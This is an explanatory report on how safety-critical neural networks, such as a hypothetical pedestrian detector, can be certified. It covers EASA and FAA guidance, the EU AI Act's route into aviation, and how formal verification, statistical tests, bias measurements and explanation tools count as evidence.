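# Verification, bias-testing and explanation tools as evidence for certifying safety-critical AI

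## What certification asks of an AI component

Certification is the process by which an authority decides whether a product is safe enough to go into use. Aircraft, medical devices, cars and nuclear plants all go through some version of it. The applicant, which is the organisation seeking approval, must supply the evidence, and the assessor, which is a regulator or independent body, judges it. For aircraft, the assessor is a public agency, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. For many medical devices in Europe, it is a private body designated by a government. Assessors seldom test a product from scratch. They read the applicant's file, sample it, ask questions and sometimes watch tests, so their decision depends heavily on the kind of evidence the file contains.

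Rules and guidance documents divide safety into objectives, which are things the applicant must achieve or show. Authorities also publish means of compliance, which are ways of meeting an objective that they are prepared to accept. An applicant may propose another way but must justify it. For conventional aircraft software, the usual means of compliance is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a standard that an international committee wrote and both agencies recognise.

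How much the applicant has to show depends on how bad a failure would be. Aviation engineers grade this with assurance levels from A to E. Level A covers functions whose failure could bring down the aircraft, level D those whose failure costs the crew a little extra work, and level E those with no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. (Car makers grade with letters too, but theirs run the other way: D is the strictest.)

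Suppose a car maker wants approval for an automatic brake. A neural network uses camera images to detect whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and ordinary software applies the brakes. In practice, car makers know how to certify the braking software, but certifying the network is difficult.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Software certification relies on tracing requirements to code. Engineers write down what the system must do, then split each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a few lines of code. They check the links in both directions to find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. Such unrequested code is a serious concern in an aircraft. The engineers then derive tests from the requirements, and a coverage tool records which parts of the code the tests run. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, either a test or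 a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Most of this does not work for a trained network. Nobody writes the rule by which the hypothetical detector tells a pedestrian from a lamp post. Engineers choose an architecture and collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes the consequences from the applicant's perspective, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Engineers cannot refine the requirement "detect pedestrians" down to the level of code, because the detail is in the training data. They also cannot trace a requirement to a weight, because no single weight has a meaning a person could read.

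Coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, one test case can give 100% coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, so a single photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of it without showing how the network would respond to a child at dusk.

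The network installed in the vehicle can also differ from the one that engineers trained. Engineers train the network on powerful computers, but it then runs on a small embedded chip, often after a conversion step, and small numerical differences can arise in the process. Test results for the trained version are evidence about the installed version only if the applicant shows that the conversion did not degrade the network.

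A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training is usually as repeatable as any other program, giving the same answer for the same image on the same hardware. The common description of AI systems as non-deterministic is therefore misleading. It appears on the page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee at the European avionics standards body that is drafting a machine-learning standard, which attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. That can be true of a system that keeps learning in service. The problem with a fixed network is that no one can predict its answer for an image that no one has tried.

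EASA's response is learning assurance, its name for evidence about the data, training and testing of a learned model. Under its definition, the applicant must show with adequate confidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the model's data, training and verification, making the diagram a W. Conventional methods still apply to everything around the network, including the code that runs it. Two industry studies, from 2020 and 2021, had concluded that those methods were not sufficient on their own.

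### Four kinds of evidence

Many tools are available for learned components, and vendors tend to describe them in similar terms. Each tool produces a proof, a statistical estimate, a measurement of a property, or material for a person to review. An assessor who mistakes one of these for another will give the applicant too much credit.

Formal verification tools can prove that a neural network has a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. For the hypothetical pedestrian detector, a verifier might prove that the network still detects the pedestrian in one particular photograph however the pixels are brightened or darkened, by up to 1%. Engineers call this local robustness. Testing could not establish it, because there are far too many possible changes to try. But the proof applies only to that photograph. A verifier cannot begin to prove that the network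 detects pedestrians in general until someone defines mathematically which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

Statistical estimates apply more widely but give weaker guarantees. They extend a result from a sample to the population it came from, with a stated confidence. Suppose the applicant tests the invented detector on 3,000 images of pedestrians and it misses none. If the true miss rate (the share of pedestrians present that the network fails to detect) were p, the probability of no misses would be (1 − p) raised to the power 3,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The applicant can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. Showing a miss rate below 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 images with no misses. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent draws from the operating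 domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Three thousand frames from thirty sunny afternoons would badly violate that assumption, but the formula would give the same result.

A measurement describes how one network behaved on one set of data. For example, a detector might miss 4% of the children and 2% of the adults in the test set, or its confidence might drop by a tenth when engineers blur the images. Such figures can be exact without supporting any conclusion about other children or other kinds of blur. To turn them into estimates, the applicant has to add a sampling plan and an interval. Similarly, if an automated search finds no images that fool the network, the applicant has learned only that this search failed, and a better one might succeed.

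Other material supports a conclusion only after someone interprets it, so its value depends on the reader. Examples include heat maps that mark which pixels influenced an output, data sheets, hazard analyses and records of labelling disputes. If the assessor would have approved a faulty network after seeing the same heat map, the heat map is weak evidence.

The one approved case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail relied mainly on test results and documents. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computation. Collins chose this function because the stakes were low, since the pilot makes the decision and the function is classified at level D. The company gave the FAA a paper covering the network's design and operating domain, its training data and procedure, and its test results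 against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on a means of compliance. The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is weak evidence about more critical functions. Collins also presumably had an advantage that the maker of a pedestrian detector lacks, because the older algorithm could supply the right answer for any test input.

The FAA has told industry that, for later projects, it expects requirements built around six characteristics of the model: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. These characteristics call for different kinds of evidence. Expected error needs a statistical estimate. An applicant can measure sensitivity, or prove a limit on it when the changes are small enough. Completeness of the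 data can be partly measured, for example by checking whether the set contains wet roads at night, but a person must also judge whether the list of conditions to check is missing any.

### What "ethics" means to a certifier

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, includes an ethics-based assessment with a long questionnaire adapted from a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI. Its headings are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Some of these topics overlap with safety engineering. If a car's pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults, the same test results reveal both a safety fault and a fairness problem.

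Tools help with parts of the list. For unfair bias, software can compare error rates between subgroups, the parts of the population for which the applicant measures performance separately. People must still decide which subgroups matter and how large a gap is tolerable. For transparency, software can generate explanations, but only trials can show whether drivers or pilots understand them. For privacy, an engineer can check that a program has blurred the faces in a dataset, but a lawyer must judge whether the company had any right to collect the images.

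Human oversight is the requirement that applicants are most tempted to meet only on paper, by writing "the pilot remains in control". EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks for a workable human role, with training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover. Simulator trials can test much of this, though they test people rather than the AI component.

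The European checklist includes the risk that an AI system de-skills the people who work with it. A driver who has relied on automatic braking for five years may scan the road less carefully, and no test before approval can observe that. Testing also can't settle who is accountable. Slides on AI in aviation hosted by ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, call for a very clear line between the responsibility of the human and that of the system, which someone has to draw in a contract or a procedure. For lost skills, accountability, the lawful use of data and public acceptance, an applicant can therefore offer only documents for review and a plan for monitoring what happens in service.

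### Aviation: guidance now, rules later

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe Europe as working from standards to applications and the United States as doing the reverse. As a result, EASA has published far more text, but very little of it is binding yet.

Issue 2 of the Concept Paper covers what EASA calls Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works in a team with one. These levels describe how much authority the machine has and are distinct from assurance levels. EASA states that the paper is not definitive or detailed guidance and does not guarantee approval. But EASA may refer to it in the documents that set conditions for a particular certification project, and an applicant who receives such a document has to respond. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept only applications whose learned parts sit below assurance levels A and B, and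 only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

EASA is developing the binding rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It divided the task into a general framework for trustworthy AI, the accompanying means of compliance and guidance, and adaptations for separate fields of aviation. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not replied to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual domains. Until the authorities adopt a final text, applicants can do little more with the NPA than guess where EASA is heading.

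The guidance has moved ahead of the rulemaking task, which still builds on Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules.

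Industry is drafting its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, which is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. The drafting group limited the first edition to levels C and D because its members could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. In 2025 they expected to publish in mid-2026. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, a group meeting on 7 December, and a companion volume of supporting information due in June 2027. The date may well slip again. Once the standard is published, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise it as a means of compliance, and both have reservations. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a model and covers too little about how the finished model performs.

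The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025), still had no detailed certification rules for AI. The agency settles new questions project by project, recording its agreements with each applicant in issue papers. The Collins altitude function was handled this way. Early approvals cover only "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed once it enters service, and exclude "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

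### The EU AI Act and how it reaches an aircraft

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes the four levels of risk into which the Act sorts AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, places heavy requirements on high-risk systems, requires some transparency from limited-risk systems, and sets no rules for the rest.

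An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(1), the route that matters for certification, covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 cover risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

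These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late. The legislators signed it on 8 July. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

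The amendment also tightened the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The hypothetical braking system meets both conditions. Functions that serve only comfort or convenience do not count as safety functions.

The Act applies directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Section B lists the laws on aircraft, cars and trains, and since July 2026 on machinery. Almost none of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in those products, which are governed by sector law instead. Articles 102 to 110 of the Act, which have applied since 27 July 2026, amend that sector law.

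Article 108, which covers aviation, places a duty on the Commission, not on the applicant. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, empowers the Commission to adopt detailed rules on areas such as design, production and operations. Article 108 amends that law so that the Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes such rules about AI systems that are safety components. The original version left gaps, and the 2026 amendment adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 to supply the technical content the Commission needs for its rules.

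The aircraft maker will therefore meet the AI Act's requirements through aviation rules, with EASA still as assessor. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission can adapt a requirement that fits aircraft badly. The August 2028 deadline applies to the maker of a medical device, while the aircraft maker's deadline depends on when the Commission's aviation rules take effect. Parallel articles on vehicle approval create the same arrangement for cars.

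### The missing European standards

The AI Act states its requirements in broad terms and relies on harmonised standards for the details. An applicant who follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity: the authorities start by assuming that it has met the matching requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard published by the standards bodies carries this presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

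The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since produced one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, but sources disagree about when it was published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that October, gives October. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of regulation, records adoption on 12 July and entry into force on 14 October, which probably explains the difference. An applicant who wants the presumption should look for the standard's reference in the Official Journal rather than rely on any of these dates.

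EN 18286, the new standard that CEN-CENELEC said "changes everything", changes rather little for an engineer building a pedestrian detector, because it covers how a company organises its governance, documentation and control over the life cycle. A company could follow it and still build a detector that misses people. The standards closer to the engineer's problem cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. All of them were drafts in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. In October the European Parliament still listed the rest of the harmonised standards as under development.

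The table gives the position in early December 2026, with a line each for cars, medical devices and nuclear plants.

| Rule or standard | Where it stands | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Guidance; gains force when EASA refers to it in a project |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed November 2025; comments closed March 2026; replies pending in September | Not binding |
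| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Released June 2026; comments closed 12 August | Not binding |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026; levels C and D only | Not binding; needs recognition by EASA and the FAA |
| FAA position | Roadmap of 2024; issue papers case by case | Roadmap not binding; each issue paper governs one applicant's project |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | In force; duties start 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Binding law from those dates; reaches Section B products only through sector law |
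| AI Act, Article 108 | Applies since 27 July 2026 | Binds the Commission when it writes aviation rules |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published 2026 | Voluntary; presumption of conformity depends on the Official Journal |
| Other harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Drafts | None yet |
| Cars: ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Voluntary; vehicle approval law binds |
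| Medical devices: Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Applies now; AI Act duties join it in August 2028 | Binding |
| Nuclear: joint principles from the Canadian, UK and US regulators | Published September 2024 | Not binding; national licensing rules govern |

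## Turning a safety or fairness requirement into checkable claims

The applicant has to restate each safety or fairness requirement as claims, which are statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute. A tool can't check directly whether a braking system is "safe" or "fair", because neither word specifies something it can measure. A claim about performance needs a quantity, a threshold and an operating domain, as in "The network misses at most 2% of pedestrians on urban roads, by day or under street lighting, at speeds up to 50 km/h." Without the threshold, no test result could refute this claim. The operating domain prevents the applicant from passing by testing only in easy conditions, such as bright daylight.

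Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) count writing traceable safety requirements among the most significant challenges in assuring machine learning. The hard part is usually justifying the number in a requirement, because an assessor must be able to check the steps that derive it from a hazard.

### From the hazard to the model

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, sets out these steps. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a network that detects road signs. The method has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first two produce the claims. Engineers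 work through the stages alongside development and go back when a later stage exposes a mistake.

In the scoping stage, engineers write safety requirements for the component without mentioning machine learning. The hazard in the York example is that a car drives through a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide this by the number of signs a car passes in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing a given sign. They then consider how many camera frames will show the sign, how the car's decision software combines them, and how far the car needs to stop in bad conditions. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements: the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than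 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In the requirements stage, engineers translate these requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. The choice is questionable, because a network that draws tighter boxes can score higher without finding more signs. Paterson and colleagues warn that one threshold can rarely represent safety, and they expect the applicant to show that a network scoring 0.90 also meets all three original requirements. Keeping three separate claims would be simpler.

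AMLAS also assumes that the earlier safety analysis identified the right requirements. If that analysis missed a hazard, every later stage can succeed and the product will still be dangerous.

### From one image to a whole encounter

Aviation engineers normally calculate failure probabilities for hardware only, and rely on a rigorous development process for software. A learned component needs both a failure probability and a rigorous process, because even a well-developed network will give some wrong answers. EASA wants performance metrics to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure will occur, although it acknowledges that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult. Its Concept Paper outlines nine steps in which the applicant lists the ways the component can fail, chooses metrics, adds a margin for the difference between measured error and error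 in use, and works out how later processing changes the result.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the arithmetic for an aircraft system that alerts pilots to no-entry signs as they taxi. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The network gets 12 images in which to find the sign, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The alert therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability p, then:

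P(no alert) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the probability to about 0.00005. On these assumptions, the system misses about one sign in 20,000 even if the network misses the sign in one image in ten.

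The requirement on the network depends heavily on the software that follows it. Pai's candidate values for p rise from about 9% to 18% as the number of detections needed for confirmation falls from seven to five. Requiring fewer detections would also let through more false alarms, an effect Pai leaves for future work.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats the 12 images as independent. They show the same sign in the same light within a few seconds, so if dirt hides the sign in the first image, it probably hides it in the others too. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none. A 10% miss rate per image then means missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent but argues that the formula only sets the requirements. To verify them, the applicant must use realistic image sequences and check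 the limits on both missed signs and missed images. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the test on sequences essential.

Similarly, if the applicant pools the frames from all signs, a detector could meet the York requirement of 95% of frames even if there is one sign in twenty that it fails to detect in any frame.

### The invented braking system

The invented car maker avoids this problem by counting encounters, which are occasions when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car must brake to avoid a collision. The hazard is that the car hits the pedestrian because the automatic brake does not react. The maker's safety analysis allows this in at most 0.1% of encounters.

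The car also carries a radar, and the brakes engage if either the camera network or the radar detects the pedestrian in time. The system therefore fails only when both miss the same person. The maker assumes that the radar misses 5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses. The camera network may then miss 2%, since 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The metric is the number of encounters in which the network gives no detection in time to stop, divided by all encounters in the test. (This invented budget leaves nothing for faults in the brakes or the ordinary software. A real one would have to.)

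The 2% limit depends on a second claim: "Of the pedestrians that the camera network misses in the operating domain, the radar misses at most 5%." This claim needs its own evidence, because the radar's miss rate over all pedestrians would support it only if the two sensors failed independently, meaning that the radar was no more likely to miss a pedestrian whom the camera had missed. If the radar missed 20% of the pedestrians whom the camera network missed, the system would fail in 0.4% of encounters, four times its 0.1% limit, even though the camera network met its own requirement. EASA also tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated.

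Fairness needs separate claims, because an average can hide a large difference between groups. If a tenth of encounters involve children, the network could miss 11% of the children and 1% of the adults and still meet the 2% limit. The maker might therefore claim that the miss rate is at most 2% in each group. Limiting the gap between the groups is a different claim, and a network that missed 10% of both would satisfy it. The maker has to defend its choice of groups and limits to the assessor.

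### Defining the operating domain

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe an aviation operating domain as a set of parameters and values taken from the operational requirements. EASA defines the domain at two levels. The "operational domain" describes where the whole system must work, and the "operational design domain" describes, in finer detail, the conditions for the learned component. The applicant has to trace the second to the first. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, so a supplier to both industries should state which level it means. In the invented example, "at night" is enough to describe the vehicle's conditions, but engineers would need ranges for street lighting, headlight glare and camera noise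 to describe the network's.

Paterson and colleagues use six features to define the conditions for their sign detector. Rain and fog each have four grades from none to high, and glare has four settings for the angle of the light. Ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to the sign each have three settings. That makes 1,728 combinations, some of which rarely or never occur. EASA asks applicants to record cases like these, where the range of one parameter depends on the value of another.

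Even this careful list omits falling snow, so a claim based on it would not cover snow. "Medium" rain could also mean different things to the people who collect the images and the people who label them. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (2025) notes that existing definitions are often too ambiguous for anyone to check whether a dataset contains the stated conditions. Rainfall in millimetres per hour would be clearer, but nobody can read it off a photograph, so the applicant would have to record it when collecting the images.

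EASA's guidance does not prescribe a method for defining these domains. Werner and colleagues propose one, which starts from the system's users and tasks and produces a table of parameters for the learned component. They tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier work on the same problem. A more detailed domain can still be incomplete, and EASA relies on experts to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

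The applicant must also decide whether a threshold applies to the whole domain or to each condition within it. Suppose that 1% of the invented car's encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and the network misses half of those pedestrians. This adds only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate, so the network could still meet the 2% limit. Paterson and colleagues require the model to meet its threshold in every listed condition, which would expose the failure in fog. Pai prefers to count failures caused by unusual inputs within a single overall error rate. A single rate is easier to use in a probability calculation, but Paterson and colleagues' approach protects people better in rare conditions if the applicant can collect enough data for each.

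### Why "detect a pedestrian" cannot be fully specified

A frame from a high-definition camera consists of more than six million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a rule that determines, for every possible set of those numbers, whether the image contains a pedestrian. If somebody did, the car maker could use that rule instead of a trained network.

People supply the missing rule one example at a time, by labelling images, so a labelled test set is only a sample of the intended behaviour. Labellers have to decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, and what to do when only a child's foot is visible behind a van. The labelling instructions settle some of these cases, which makes them part of the specification, and an assessor should read them as carefully as the requirements.

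Some learned components do not have this problem. Like the Collins altitude function, Werner and colleagues' collision-avoidance system has a reference for the right answers. The reference is a very large table of precalculated advice for pilots, which the system's neural networks compress.

For pedestrian detection, engineers can specify parts of the behaviour. One option is to require local robustness, which needs no definition of a pedestrian because it only compares the network's outputs on similar images. Another is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Agogino notes in *AI Verification Tools* that engineers can define requirements for this outer loop even when the perception component is complex. "The car stops at least one metre before the pedestrian" involves only positions and speeds, which engineers can read exactly from a simulator. The test result still depends on how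 closely the simulated images resemble what the real camera would record.

### Tools for writing requirements

NASA's FRET translates requirements that engineers write in a restricted form of English into temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and timing that other programs can check. The restricted English has set places for the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. For the invented car, a requirement might read: "When a pedestrian is in the path and the speed is at most 50 km/h, the brake controller shall command braking within 0.3 seconds."

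The translation forces engineers to settle details that ordinary English leaves open, such as whether the 0.3 seconds restart if the pedestrian steps back and then forward again. But FRET treats "a pedestrian is in the path" as a variable that is either true or false, and in the moving car only the sensors can supply its value. So the tool can make the requirement on the brake controller exact while leaving the meaning of "pedestrian" as vague as before.

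Agogino also describes AdvoCATE, another NASA tool, which links hazards to requirements and keeps logs of the evidence. An assessor can use these links to find hazards with no matching requirement, but not hazards that nobody entered. Other tools in the same collection are used once the requirements exist. SafeDNN extracts rules from a neural network and tries to verify properties from them, AdaStress searches for inputs or situations that cause failures, and R2U2 checks temporal-logic requirements while a system runs.

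### Signs of a badly chosen claim

A claim may use the wrong metric if the metric improves while the hazard does not. Suppose a new version of the invented network detects pedestrians in 97% of images, up from 95%. The gain could come entirely from people whom the old version already detected in most frames. If the number of people missed throughout an encounter has not fallen, the car is no safer. An assessor can check this by asking for that number alongside the image detection rate for both versions.

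Applicants can look for the problem before they train anything. One way to validate requirements under AMLAS is to simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. The hypothetical car maker could replace the network with a simple program that misses exactly 2% of pedestrians. It could spread the misses at random in one run and concentrate them in the dark or at the highest speeds in others. If some arrangements cause far more serious collisions than others, the claim needs separate limits for those conditions.

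Another sign is an operating domain narrower than real use. A claim restricted to daylight can remain true even if the car hits people at night. The assessor should compare the stated domain with the conditions in which the product lets people use the function. If automatic braking stays active after dark, the applicant must either extend the claim to darkness or show that the system recognises darkness and responds safely.

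Some mismatches appear only in service. EASA asks applicants to decide in advance which data to record and which thresholds would show that a design assumption no longer holds. For the hypothetical car, useful data would include the share of encounters outside the stated domain and near misses in which the network met its requirement. Repeated near misses of that kind would suggest that the requirement itself is wrong.

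### Choosing a tool for each claim

The table matches typical claims to tools. The objective numbers come from Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, and the final Issue 3 may change them. SA stands for safety assessment, DA for the requirements and architecture of the learned component, DM for data management, LM for the learning process, IMP for the installed model, ET for ethics and EXP for explainability.

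| Claim | Tool family | Kind of assurance | EASA objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement has one exact meaning | Requirement-writing tools, such as FRET | Formal text for review and for use by other tools | DA-07 | An exact requirement can still address the wrong hazard |
| Every known hazard leads to a requirement | Traceability tools, such as AdvoCATE | Material for review | SA-01 | Unknown hazards stay invisible |
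| The data cover the operating domain | Data-coverage tools | Measurement | DM-07 | Conditions missing from the list go unchecked |
| The network misses at most 2% of pedestrians | Statistical testing | Statistical estimate | LM-09; IMP-06 for the installed model | Fails if the test data differ from real use |
| A 1% change in brightness does not hide the pedestrian in a given image | Formal verifiers | Proof | LM-13 | Covers only that image and that kind of change |
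| A search of difficult conditions finds no failure | Stress-testing tools, such as AdaStress | Measurement | LM-13 | A better search might find one |
| The radar misses at most 5% of the pedestrians that the camera misses | Paired tests of both sensors | Statistical estimate | SA-01 | A good camera leaves few misses to study |
| The system recognises inputs outside its domain | Run-time monitors | Measured detection rate | SA-01 | Some unfamiliar inputs look normal |
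| The miss rate is at most 2% for children and for adults | Bias-testing tools | Measurement; an estimate if the sampling supports it | ET-01 | Small or unnamed subgroups |
| The network responds to the person and not the background | Attribution methods | Material for review | EXP objectives | A convincing picture can mislead |
| Assumptions about the domain still hold in service | Logging and drift detection | Measurement | SA-02, SA-03 | People are already exposed when the problem appears |

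## Testing data and measuring performance

The invented car maker claims that its camera network misses at most 2% of pedestrians in its operating domain. To support that claim with tests, it must show that its test data resemble the encounters the car will have on the road, and that the miss rate it measures will hold for people the network has never seen. EASA has objectives for both, and it commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find out which tools could help applicants meet them. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers work by Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. Its views are the consortium's and do not bind EASA.

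### Checking the data against the domain

EASA asks for data that are complete and representative. Complete data cover all the requirements and the whole operating domain. Representative data are independent samples from the distribution found in operation. If children at night make up 1% of real encounters, a dataset with none is incomplete, and one in which they make up 20% is unrepresentative.

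The simplest check of completeness is to divide the domain into cells, such as "dusk, light rain, 30 to 40 km/h", and count the examples in each. An empty cell is a gap in the data. The number of cells grows quickly as features are added. The six features of the York sign detector give 1,728 combinations, and putting 149 test cases in each (the minimum for showing a 2% miss rate, as explained below) would take about 257,000 cases. Applicants usually have to merge cells or accept thin coverage of some, and the assessor should ask for their reasons.

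Counting also works only for conditions that somebody has listed and recorded. EASA notes that nobody can list every possible image background, so it describes tools that work on the images themselves. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots every example along two or three of them. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and treats clusters and holes as possible signs of missing data. That expectation seems too strong for street scenes, because real traffic is clustered too. A two-dimensional plot also discards most of the information that distinguishes a child from a bollard. Another tool calculates each image's entropy, a measure of how varied its content is, which can reveal that the dataset has too few complex scenes.

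The applicant checks whether the data are representative by comparing them with real operating conditions. For simple quantities such as brightness or time of day, standard statistical tests can compare the two distributions. Passing means only that the test found no difference, and a small dataset can pass even when it is badly skewed. For images, EASA describes a discriminator, a program that estimates the probability that a dataset came from the operating domain. The applicant checks the discriminator on datasets from inside and outside the domain, which don't need labels. All these comparisons need reliable information about real conditions, which the applicant often lacks.

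Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. The MLEAP Consortium notes that developers must add examples of rare cases for a network to learn them, so the data no longer match the proportions in real use. In testing, the applicant can correct for this mismatch by measuring each condition separately and weighting the results by their share of real use. If the invented network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night, and a tenth of real encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. With this weighting, the applicant can collect extra night cases without biasing the total.

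### Keeping the test set independent

Engineers use a training set to adjust the network's weights, a validation set to choose between versions, and a test set to judge the result. For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should have no data point in common with the other two. This rule still allows near-duplicates. Two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points, but a network trained on one has practically seen the other. The invented car maker should split its data by drive or, better, by city, so that the same pedestrian does not appear in both the test set and another set.

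Software can catch some mistakes in the data. The MLEAP Consortium ran Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool, on photographs of aircraft damage. Cleanlab lists near-duplicate images, outliers and probable labelling errors. Tools like this detect accidental copies more reliably than pairs of different photographs of the same street.

A test set also loses value with use. If engineers study the network's failures on the test set to improve it, the test data have in effect become training data. EASA warns that going back to an earlier step in this way may invalidate the test set, and the applicant would then need a new one. An assessor should therefore ask for a log of every version that the applicant ran on the test set, including those it abandoned.

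### Perturbation and simulation tests

Two EASA objectives deal with disturbed inputs. LM-12 covers stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across the whole domain. LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog. It also covers inputs from outside the domain and "adversarial" cases chosen to cause errors. The MLEAP Consortium points out that the international ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for all of this. A supplier's "robustness report" may therefore cover only one of EASA's two objectives.

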